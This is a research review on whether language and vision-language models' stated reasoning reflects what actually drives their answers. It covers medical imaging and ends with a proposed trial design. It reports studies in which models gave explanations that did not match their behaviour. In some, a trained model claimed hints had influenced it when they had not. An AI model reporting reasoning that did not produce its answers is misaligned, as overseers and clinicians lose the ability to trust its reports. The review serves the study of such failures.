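The main experiments used planted persuading cues, which favour an answer option. Hase and Potts also tried dissuading cues, which count against an option, such as a hidden comment marking it as incorrect. Dissuading cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers 18% of the time, almost as often as persuading cues (22%).

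| Type of cue | G-mean before training | G-mean after training |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading | 34 | 72 |
| Dissuading | 53 | 57 |

The model learned the training examples with dissuading cues perfectly but did not generalize to new questions. The cues used words such as "incorrect", and Hase and Potts connect the result with earlier findings that language models handle negation poorly.

Nobody has run the experiment with medical findings, so any implication for diagnosis is an inference. A counterfactual trace works partly by ruling something out. "No separate segmental consolidation" counts against pneumonia, just as the hidden comment counts against an option. If the weakness extends to clinical evidence, training might teach a model to report accurately that septal lines moved it towards oedema, without making its account of why it rejected pneumonia any more reliable.

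The parallel is imperfect, because a comment that labels an answer as wrong is not a clinical finding. But every question had only two options, so evidence against one was also evidence for the other, and the training still did not carry over. The form of the evidence may therefore matter more than what it logically implies. Present and absent findings need separate scores, because an average over both could hide the failure.

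### Explanations that mislead a strong observer

*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, gives a less favourable picture of training models to explain themselves. Its pipeline, CHIVE, searches ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's parameters had misled the model. When the investigator changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

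The researchers used thousands of these investigations to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on two separate tasks. One was to answer a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. The other was to write an open-ended explanation that named the causes and the edits supporting them.

Yes-or-no training improved both models on investigations they had not trained on, including some from a different source of prompts. On these, they roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. They also improved at judging whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although CHIVE's training did not target hints.

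The models could have learned general facts about how the target model behaves, as an outside observer would, without learning to inspect their own workings. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse was also true.

Open-ended training gave mixed results. The table shows how often the models said a hint had caused their answer, both when it had and when it had not.

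| Model and hint | Blamed the hint when it mattered: before → after | Blamed the hint when it did not: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 1% → 84% | 1% → 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, cue in an exam question | 9% → 59% | 1% → 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 61% | 0% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in an exam question | 38% → 70% | 3% → 29% |

The small model learned to say the hint had influenced its answer, almost regardless of whether it had. Counting only these admissions would have made the training look very successful. The large model did learn to distinguish the two cases, but it still often said the hint had influenced its answer when it hadn't. On the more varied investigations, the trained explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones.

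These results seem to conflict with those of Hase and Potts, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Hase and Potts, with planted cues | *Would this change your answer?*, open-ended training |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Two-option questions with one obvious cue | Long conversations with several possible causes |
| Training target | Reasoning that let a simulator predict the model correctly | Reports written by an investigating model, some of them probably wrong in part |
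| When the model explains | Before it answers | After it answers |
| Test | One simulator, compared with seeing the answer but no reasoning | Five simulators, compared with seeing the whole conversation |

The difference in targets probably matters a lot. Hase and Potts discarded any rewrite that did not lead to a correct prediction. CHIVE's reports described edits with measured effects, but nobody checked whether each report helped an observer predict further edits. A model trained on these reports can learn the confident, specific style of an investigation without learning which causes apply to a new case.

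The test with a strong observer is also harder. A strong observer can already infer a lot from a full conversation, so an explanation has to be correct and add something new to help it, whereas almost any sensible suggestion can help a weak observer.

The two projects got nearly the same results on their most similar tasks. *Would this change your answer?* notes that Hase and Potts' gain fell from about 35 points with planted cues to about 2 with more general questions. A medical model might face both situations. A colleague's opinion on the request form is like a planted cue, while a diagnosis that rests on several overlapping findings is more like a CHIVE investigation.

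### Changing the behaviour instead of the explanation

When a model's explanation does not match its behaviour, developers can correct either one. If a model cites septal lines but bases its diagnosis on the request form, they could train it to mention the form or, as a doctor would usually prefer, to use the septal lines.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, put both options in one training objective:

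L = λ L_behaviour + (1 − λ) L_explanation

In one study, a language model stated its rule for a type of sensitive request, and the rule was compared with its responses. To make the two match, training changed only the explanation when the parameter λ was 0, and only the behaviour when λ was 1. Training the explanations raised an outside model's accuracy at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour instead cut failures on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%.

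These rules describe a whole category of requests, not what produced a particular answer. For a single diagnosis, the equivalent of training the behaviour is making the answer depend on the stated findings. LIFT is meant to do this for text-only models.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one step of a model's reasoning with an irrelevant fact from a similar field, and the model writes the rest again. The score for step i is

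s_i = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

where q is the question, a is the original answer, r is the original reasoning and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the version with the replaced step and a new continuation. A score of 0 means that the replacement made no difference to the original answer's probability. A score of 3 means that it made the answer about 20 times less likely.

They keep altered traces that score between 0.5 and 8, since lower scores usually mean that the model ignored the change and higher ones that the text became incoherent. They then fine-tune the model on these traces, giving more weight to those with higher scores. They train only on the text after the replaced step, so the model learns to continue from the irrelevant fact but not to write it.

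To protect accuracy, the team also adds the correct answer to the end of the higher-scoring examples. This works against the main aim, because the model learns to give the right answer after disrupted reasoning. Adding the answers at full weight raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39% to 87%, but lowered its average step score from 3.14 to 1.33.

The next table compares LIFT with models fine-tuned only on final answers. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

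| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K step score | StrategyQA accuracy | StrategyQA step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50% → 41% | 1.16 → 1.71 | 77% → 84% | 0.07 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% → 87% | 0.58 → 1.33 | 87% → 91% | 0.09 → 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90% → 90% | 0.59 → 1.12 | 87% → 86% | 0.03 → 0.58 |

The answers became more sensitive to the reasoning in every case. Two measures that LIFT does not train directly also rose, including one based on cutting the reasoning short, so the models had not merely learned to react to odd facts. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral's GSM8K score fell by nine points, more than the margins of error they give.

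The comparison model never trained on reasoning, so some of the benefit could come from practising any kind of step-by-step reasoning. A higher score is also not always better. A careful reader would ignore an irrelevant fact, but LIFT selects examples in which such a fact misled the model. As in Bhowal and Mahanta's test, a model that follows altered text may simply be deferring to it. When a model reads a radiograph, LIFT could make it less likely to correct a false finding by checking the image again.

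Swaroop and colleagues leave images for future work and note that their collection of facts may not suit medical reasoning. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Be Faithful When Response*, apply a related idea to VLMs. They delete one step at a time from correct reasoning, then give the model the image, the question and the remaining steps. They keep the reasoning only if another VLM gives it full marks for grounding and consistency and at least one deletion makes the answer wrong. This left 60,000 examples from an initial 137,568 questions about diagrams, charts, science and geometry.

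Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-2B on 20,000 of these examples raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 79.0%. But Gao and colleagues did not compare this with fine-tuning on unfiltered reasoning for the same questions, so the gain may have nothing to do with the deletion test. They also did not repeat that test on the trained model, so they cannot show that training made its answers depend more on its reasoning.

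### Facial movements as findings

*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026) describes the closest visual experiment, which uses photographs of faces. Researchers divide facial expressions into action units, which are small muscle movements such as lowering the brow. The paper's system, FACR, uses these movements much as a radiologist uses findings. It turns a photograph into a list of activations between 0 and 1, one for each movement, and predicts pain or an emotion from that list. A small language model then writes an explanation.

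Pain is a useful test because a standard formula defines its intensity:

pain = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

Each AU is a numbered movement, so the researchers know which six movements should matter. During training, they set one activation to zero at a time. If the movement is in the formula, the pain score should fall by at least a set margin. If it is not, the score should stay the same. The two losses are

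L_sensitivity = mean of max(0, γ − s(ŷ − ŷ_without))

L_invariance = mean of (ŷ − ŷ_without)²

where ŷ is the original score, ŷ_without is the score after the removal, γ is the margin, and s is 1 if the movement supports the prediction and −1 if it opposes it. The first loss applies to the movements that should matter and the second to the rest.

Huynh and colleagues tested this on 48,398 video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain, always evaluating the system on someone who was not in its training data. The comparison system was identical except that it was trained without these two losses.

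| | Without the two losses | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the movements used and the formula | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Relevant removals that changed the score as expected | 43% | 59% |
| Irrelevant removals that left the score almost unchanged | 61% | 91% |
| Pain detection (area under the curve) | 0.83 | 0.79 |

This is the clearest evidence here that training can make a visual prediction depend on chosen findings, and the comparison isolates the effect of the two losses. Detection became slightly worse. The agreement score measures how well the system follows a formula the researchers supplied, so it does not show that the system discovered what pain looks like.

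In a second experiment, on emotions, the results depended heavily on the links between facial movements and emotions that the researchers supplied. When they shuffled these links, the system learned to follow the wrong ones. When the links came from an established reference, 59% of the movements the system used were really present in the face, compared with only 24% when the links were learned from noisy labels. A medical version would likewise be limited by the accuracy of its list of which findings indicate which disease.

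The written explanations needed a separate fix. Huynh and colleagues first trained the language model only to name the active movements. When they removed a movement from the activations, the model stopped mentioning it only 6% of the time. It was adding movements that usually occur together or accompany the emotion. A VLM that has learned to write "septal lines" whenever it diagnoses oedema would make the same mistake.

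The solution was to restrict what the language model could write. The less active a movement is, the more the system lowers the probability of the word for it, so the model rarely names an inactive one. With this restriction, removing a relevant movement also removed its mention from the text 62% of the time. The system also copies the stated emotion from its prediction instead of letting the language model choose. The explanation therefore doesn't influence the prediction, but the same activations shape both, so there is still reason to expect the text to be accurate.

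All these tests change the system's internal activations, not the photograph. A medical version could therefore pass every one even if a scanner's marker triggered its activation for "septal lines".

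## Designing a comparison that isolates the effect of counterfactual reasoning

A trial of counterfactual traces would train copies of one medical VLM on the same films and diagnoses, changing only the accompanying reasoning. The model must be open because the team must train it and later replace its reasoning with edited text. The table lists the trial's arms, or comparison groups.

| Arm | Training material |
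|---|---|
| Untouched | None |
| Answers only | Film, question and diagnosis |
| Ordinary | The same, with an ordinary trace before the diagnosis |
| Counterfactual | The same, with a counterfactual trace of equal length |
| Mismatched | The same, with a counterfactual trace whose alternative diagnosis comes from another case |
| Ordinary, altered images | Ordinary traces, with altered versions of some films |
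| Counterfactual, altered images | Counterfactual traces, with the same altered films |

Each comparison between arms answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Answers only against untouched | More training on these films and diagnoses |
| Ordinary against answers only | Learning to write reasoning |
| Counterfactual against ordinary | Saying what an alternative diagnosis would look like |
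| Counterfactual against mismatched | Choosing an alternative that fits the case |
| Ordinary traces with and without altered images | Training on altered images |
| The counterfactual advantage with altered images, minus the advantage without them | Whether altered images make counterfactual text more useful |

The main comparison is between the arm trained on counterfactual explanations and the arm trained on ordinary ones. Arms without altered images should get extra unedited films, so that every trained arm has the same number of examples and the same mix of answers. As in the lesion-erasure experiments, the altered films need control edits and findings confined to a small area, so a lung nodule would suit this part of the trial better than pulmonary oedema.

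### Making the traces differ in only one way

Radiologists should first list the findings that are present and absent on each film. One language model can then write both the ordinary and the counterfactual trace from that list. The ordinary trace shown earlier for the oedema case does not mention that segmental consolidation is absent, so it would need a sentence saying so. Otherwise the counterfactual arm would learn from an extra finding as well as from the counterfactual reasoning.

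When matching ordinary traces to counterfactual ones, equal content matters more than equal length. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares long and short reasoning in 25 text models and reports little benefit from length alone. The exceptions were one family's released models and, on school mathematics, models without special training in reasoning. The extra text that did help mostly checked earlier steps, which counterfactual traces also do. Padding ordinary traces with checks would therefore make the effect of counterfactual reasoning harder to isolate.

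The style of the traces can also affect the results. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models often learned more from model-written reasoning with wrong answers than from correct reasoning written by people, partly because the model-written text was closer to what they would have produced. Using one writer for both kinds of trace reduces differences in style. The team should also measure how probable each set of traces is under the model before training, since unfamiliar phrasing could put the counterfactual arm at a disadvantage.

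For the patient with oedema, a mismatched trace would keep the real findings and the right diagnosis but describe what a pneumothorax would look like, rather than what pneumonia would look like. Every statement would still be true, but the contrast would not help a model choose between oedema and pneumonia. The team would create these mismatches by shuffling the alternatives among the training cases, which keeps each alternative equally common in both arms. They would then reshuffle any alternatives that happen to fit their new case.

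If the mismatched arm did as well as the counterfactual arm, the benefit would probably come from the format. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, show that this is possible, at least for small text models trained from scratch on artificial mathematics problems. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar difficulty. On longer problems they scored 16% to 17%, close to the 15% they would get by always answering zero, while a model trained on correct traces scored 58% to 83%. The trial therefore needs some harder and less familiar cases, because the two arms could look alike on an easy test.

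### Why some copies should learn only the answers

Reasoning can make a medical VLM less accurate. Without an arm trained only on answers, a trial might show that counterfactual traces work better than ordinary ones without revealing that both are worse than no reasoning.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, gave seven VLMs five sets of medical questions, asking for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning lowered every model's average accuracy, by 1.4 to 14.3 points, and lowered 34 of the 35 scores on individual question sets. The prompts also asked for different answer formats, so some of the loss may come from how the answers were scored.

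Wu and colleagues think the main problem is that a model misreads the image early on and then reasons from its mistake. As evidence, they report that giving Qwen3-VL-8B a box around the relevant region and an expert-level description of the image raised its accuracy on one set of questions from 66% to 84% with reasoning, and from 72% to 84% without.

By contrast, *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) found that asking MedGemma-4B to describe a skin lesion before naming the disease raised its accuracy on all five datasets, for example from 16.7% to 24.8% on Fitzpatrick17k. A short description of the image may help where a long chain of inference does not. But both results come from changing only the prompt, so they can't be used to predict what training on traces will do.

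The trial should test every model both answering directly and reasoning first. This distinguishes the benefit of training on reasoning traces from the benefit of writing one before answering. The answers-only model will write reasoning if prompted, but it won't have been trained to, so its arm is mainly useful for comparing accuracy.

### Testing without the evidence

A model can give confident, stable answers without using the image. In October 2026, Felizzi and colleagues tested a leading VLM on 60 questions from the Italian state medical exam, with either the real image or a white placeholder of the same size. In earlier runs, the model had consistently given the same correct answer to 38 of them with and without the image. It identified the placeholder as blank on 35 questions but still answered 29 of those.

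When the researchers then claimed that three specialists favoured another option, the model changed 94% of its answers with the real image and 98% with the blank one. When they only asked it to reconsider, it changed 63% and 52%, respectively. Answers based on the image were therefore no harder to change. These figures come from one model and at most 56 questions, but they give good reason not to use stability as a measure of grounding.

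Another check is to hide only the relevant part of the image and see whether the model still gives a diagnosis. In the dermatology study, MedGemma-4B diagnosed 88% of 200 images in which the lesion was masked, usually as basal cell carcinoma. When asked to describe the lesion first, it declined to diagnose 72% of the time, up from 12%. An ordinary trace that begins with a description might have a similar effect, so counterfactual traces should have to do better than ordinary ones, not just better than the original model.

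The trial needs both blank images and images with the finding erased, because a blank image reveals answers that come from the text, while an erased finding can also reveal answers that come from the rest of the film. The exam questions included a written case and five options, from which a model could often work out the answer. Gurram and colleagues asked only whether a finding was present, and false reports were common when lesions were erased but absent when the image was grey.

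### Choosing the outcomes

| Outcome | Test | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Image → findings | Erase a finding, or edit the film elsewhere | The reasoning drops the finding only after the erasure |
| Findings → answer | Change the findings in the reasoning and keep the film | The answer changes to match |
| Image → answer | Use the same erasures, plus unedited pairs of films from the same patient | The answer changes only when the evidence does |
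| Accuracy | Use unedited films, scoring separately those on which a known shortcut misleads | More correct answers in both groups |
| Prediction by an observer | Ask an observer to predict answers to changed films, with and without the reasoning | The reasoning helps, and helps most with the model that wrote it |

For films on which the model originally stated the finding, the first outcome can be a gap like the one Gurram and colleagues used for answers:

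findings gap = Pr(finding no longer stated | erased) − Pr(finding no longer stated | control edit)

The team should also count the specific findings that a model describes when the image is blank. Zafar and colleagues define a metric of this kind for claims that remain in the reasoning when the image is removed.

The second outcome is the Mediation Faithfulness Score under forced continuation. The standard edit for this score changes only one clinical detail. Deleting only the septal lines from the oedema trace would leave the batwing opacities, so the text would still support oedema. The editor should instead replace all the findings that separate the two diagnoses, and delete the concluding sentence because the model could otherwise copy the answer from it.

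The "If" sentences in the counterfactual format also state which findings would indicate pneumonia, which shows the model how to respond to the edited findings. A higher score could therefore come from this help rather than from training. To check, the team can test every model on edited text in both formats. If the model trained on ordinary traces improves just as much when it receives the "If" sentences, counterfactual training has not strengthened the link between stated reasoning and diagnosis.

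**Swapping the reasoning between two versions of a film.** Invented edits may contain findings that the model would never have written. The team can avoid this by using reasoning that the model wrote itself. Let F be a film with consolidation and F′ the same film with the consolidation erased. The model writes reasoning R for F and R′ for F′. The team removes the conclusions, then has the model answer from F with R′ in place of its own reasoning. If A(film, reasoning) is the share of cases in which the model answers "pneumonia", then

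total effect = A(F, R) − A(F′, R′)

effect through the reasoning = A(F, R) − A(F, R′)

effect around the reasoning = A(F, R′) − A(F′, R′)

Suppose the model answers "pneumonia" for 90% of the original films, 20% of the erased ones, and 40% of the original films when it is given the reasoning from the erased version. The total effect of the erasure is 70 percentage points, of which 50 come from the change in reasoning and 20 from the change in the film itself. The split can differ if the team instead pairs the erased films with the original reasoning, so it should report both results.

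### How many cases the trial needs

In the tests by Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, MedGemma's mediation score was 56% or 62%, depending on the method. Suppose the ordinary arm scores 55% and the team wants to detect a rise to 65%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size), and treating the arms as independent, the number of eligible cases in each arm is

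n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2275) / 0.01 ≈ 373

Here p₁ is 0.55, p₂ is 0.65, and the values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. About 74.5% of MedGemma's closed questions were eligible, so 373 eligible cases would require about 500 questions. Detecting a rise from 55% to only 60% would take about 1,530 eligible cases per arm.

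**Pairing.** The arms will not really be independent, because every model answers the same questions. Let *d* be the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models follows the edit. The number of shared eligible cases is then

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − 0.01)]² / 0.01

The trial needs about 233 cases if *d* is 0.30 and about 155 if *d* is 0.20. Since *d* isn't known in advance, planning for 373 cases is safer unless a pilot provides an estimate. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can run this kind of calculation by simulation when results on shared questions are correlated.

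Eligibility depends on each model's own answers and reasoning, so training could change which cases qualify. A model whose reasoning mentions more findings might have fewer eligible cases, and those might be the easy ones. The team should report the share of eligible cases in each arm and compare scores on the cases eligible in both arms.

A higher mediation score should not count as success if the findings have become less dependent on the image. The trial could therefore require both a rise in the mediation score and evidence that the findings gap has not fallen by more than, say, 5 points. Because both results are required, the trial needs no correction for testing two outcomes, but its chance of success is lower. If each test had 80% power and the two were uncorrelated, the chance of passing both would be only 64%. Raising the power of each to 90% would increase that chance to 81% and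 require about 500 eligible cases per arm for the mediation score. The sample size for the findings gap needs a separate calculation and could well be larger.

The comparison involving altered images also needs more cases. It is a difference between two differences, which has about twice the variance of a single difference, so detecting a 10-point effect would take roughly 750 eligible cases in each of four arms.

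For the remaining comparisons, *evalci* applies corrections to every pair of models, not just the interesting ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a single statistical model for all the arms, which accounts for differences in question difficulty and for similar results on related questions.

### Repeating the training and separating the patients

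The 373 cases can show that two trained models differ, but not that the type of trace caused the difference, because models trained on identical data with different seeds also differ. A seed is the number that sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a text model three times on the same Greek data with different seeds, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured.

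They estimate the number of seeds per arm as

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28)σ / Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds (4.4 points in their case), Δ is the effect to detect, and 1.28 corresponds to 90% power. A 6.3-point effect would need about 11 seeds per arm, and a 3.2-point effect about 40.

The noise can also differ between arms. In the lesion-erasure project, the evidence sensitivity gap had a standard deviation across three seeds of 0.107 without counterfactual images and 0.019 with them. A single run from the noisier arm could easily mislead. Nobody has measured how much mediation scores vary between seeds, so a pilot should measure that before the team decides how many runs to do.

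Using the same set of seeds in both arms allows a paired test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes one that treats each seed as a single observation, however many questions the models answer. The test takes the difference between the arms for each seed, then compares the sum of these differences with the sums produced by every possible combination of signs. With five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.063, so even five differences in the same direction would not be significant at the 5% level. With six pairs, the p-value can reach 0.031. Six seeds for each of the two main arms and three for each of the other four trained arms would require 24 training runs.

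Results can change even without retraining. When Felizzi and colleagues repeated identical runs with the model's random word choice turned off, 5% to 8% of the answers still changed. The trial should run each test more than once to measure this variation.

The team should assign patients to training, validation or testing before anyone edits a film or writes a trace. Otherwise a model might be trained on the edited version of a film and tested on the original. Gurram and colleagues split their data by patient where their sources identified patients, and elsewhere kept near-identical images together. A patient's follow-up films should stay in the same group because they may share an unusual anatomy or an implanted device.

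Several questions about one patient also provide less information than the same number about different patients. VQA-RAD has 3,515 questions on about 315 images, or roughly 11 per image. The simplest solution is to use one question per patient for the main test. Films from at least one hospital should be used only for testing, and the team should leave some of the test set untouched until it has finalized the models and the analysis.

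### Reading four possible results

The figures in this table are invented. The top row shows results for the arm trained on ordinary traces, and the other four show possible results for the counterfactual arm. Both gaps and the observer's gain are in percentage points. "Answer gap" refers to the evidence sensitivity gap.

| Result | Accuracy | Findings gap | Mediation score | Answer gap | Observer's gain |
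|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traces | 75% | 40 | 55% | 40 | 6 |
| A | 76% | 57 | 66% | 56 | 11 |
| B | 81% | 41 | 55% | 41 | 6 |
| C | 75% | 27 | 70% | 26 | 11 |
| D | 77% | 58 | 44% | 57 | 10 |

**Result A** is what advocates of counterfactual traces hope for. The stated findings depend more on the film, and the answer depends more on the findings. Accuracy hardly changes, so an accuracy benchmark alone would not show the improvement. If the mismatched arm gave the same figures, the team could not attribute the improvement to the choice of alternative.

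In **Result B**, the model becomes more accurate but shows no sign of more faithful reasoning. It may have learned more about the diseases or become better at guessing from the question. Comparing its accuracy on blank images and on films where the shortcut leads to the wrong diagnosis would help distinguish these explanations.

In **Result C**, the answers depend more on the text and less on the image. Suppose the model writes "consolidation" because the request form mentions a fever, then bases its diagnosis on that word. Its reasoning now determines its answer, but the film has less influence on both. If a trial measured only mediation, this would count as a success. The observer's gain would not reveal the problem either, because the answer is easier to predict when the text determines it. This model could be worse for a hospital than the ordinary one.

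**Result D** is harder to judge because the findings and the answer both follow the film more closely, but the answer follows edited text less often. The model may have learned to reject text that contradicts the film, which would be useful. It may also read the film twice, once for the reasoning and once for the answer. The swap test can help because R′ describes the same film with one finding removed, and the effect around the reasoning shows how much the film affects the answer when the text stays the same. The explanations could still be accurate, but the trial would not have shown that they produced the answers.

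### Testing the explanations with clinicians

Clinicians can become more confident in a model without getting better at noticing its mistakes. An early experiment, *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), asked two radiologists to rate their confidence in 240 predictions from an image classifier that wrote no text. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw each prediction with heat maps, and again with a short video in which software gradually removed the features that the classifier had used.

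The videos raised radiologists' confidence in the classifier's correct predictions by 0.15 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in false positives rose by 0.04, which could be due to chance, and false positives remained hard to detect. The videos sometimes exposed an error, such as when the classifier had mistaken an implanted port for a mass and the video showed the port shrinking. The study is now mainly of historical interest. It measured only confidence in the classifier, so it cannot show whether the radiologists' diagnoses would have improved.

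The comparison should measure clinicians' reliance on the system separately from their stated confidence in it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, warns that reliance can change while stated confidence stays the same. Bad advice can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

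In the clinicians' part of the trial, each radiologist would first record a diagnosis from the film and the request form. The radiologist would then see the model's diagnosis, accompanied by either no reasoning, an ordinary trace or a counterfactual trace, and record a final diagnosis and a confidence rating. To keep the comparison fair, the model's diagnosis for a given film should be the same in all three conditions. Each radiologist should see each film only once, and the condition assigned to each film should rotate between radiologists.

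The comparison must include enough films that the model misdiagnoses to measure how often readers reject its mistakes. Suppose a reader chooses between two diagnoses on each of 100 films, and the model is right on 80. Only the other 20 films can be used for this measurement.

| | Ordinary traces | Counterfactual traces |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the model's answer when it was right | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
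| Rejected the model's answer when it was wrong | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 78 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The reader makes more correct diagnoses with counterfactual traces but catches fewer of the model's mistakes. If the model were right on only half the films, the same rates would give 60 correct diagnoses with ordinary traces and 57 or 58 with counterfactual ones. The team should therefore report separately how often the reader accepts the model's right answers and how often the reader rejects its wrong ones.

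The team could also include films for which the earlier tests showed that the stated findings did not determine the model's answer. If radiologists rely on the model as much for these films as for the others, reading the explanations has not helped them tell which explanations are faithful.
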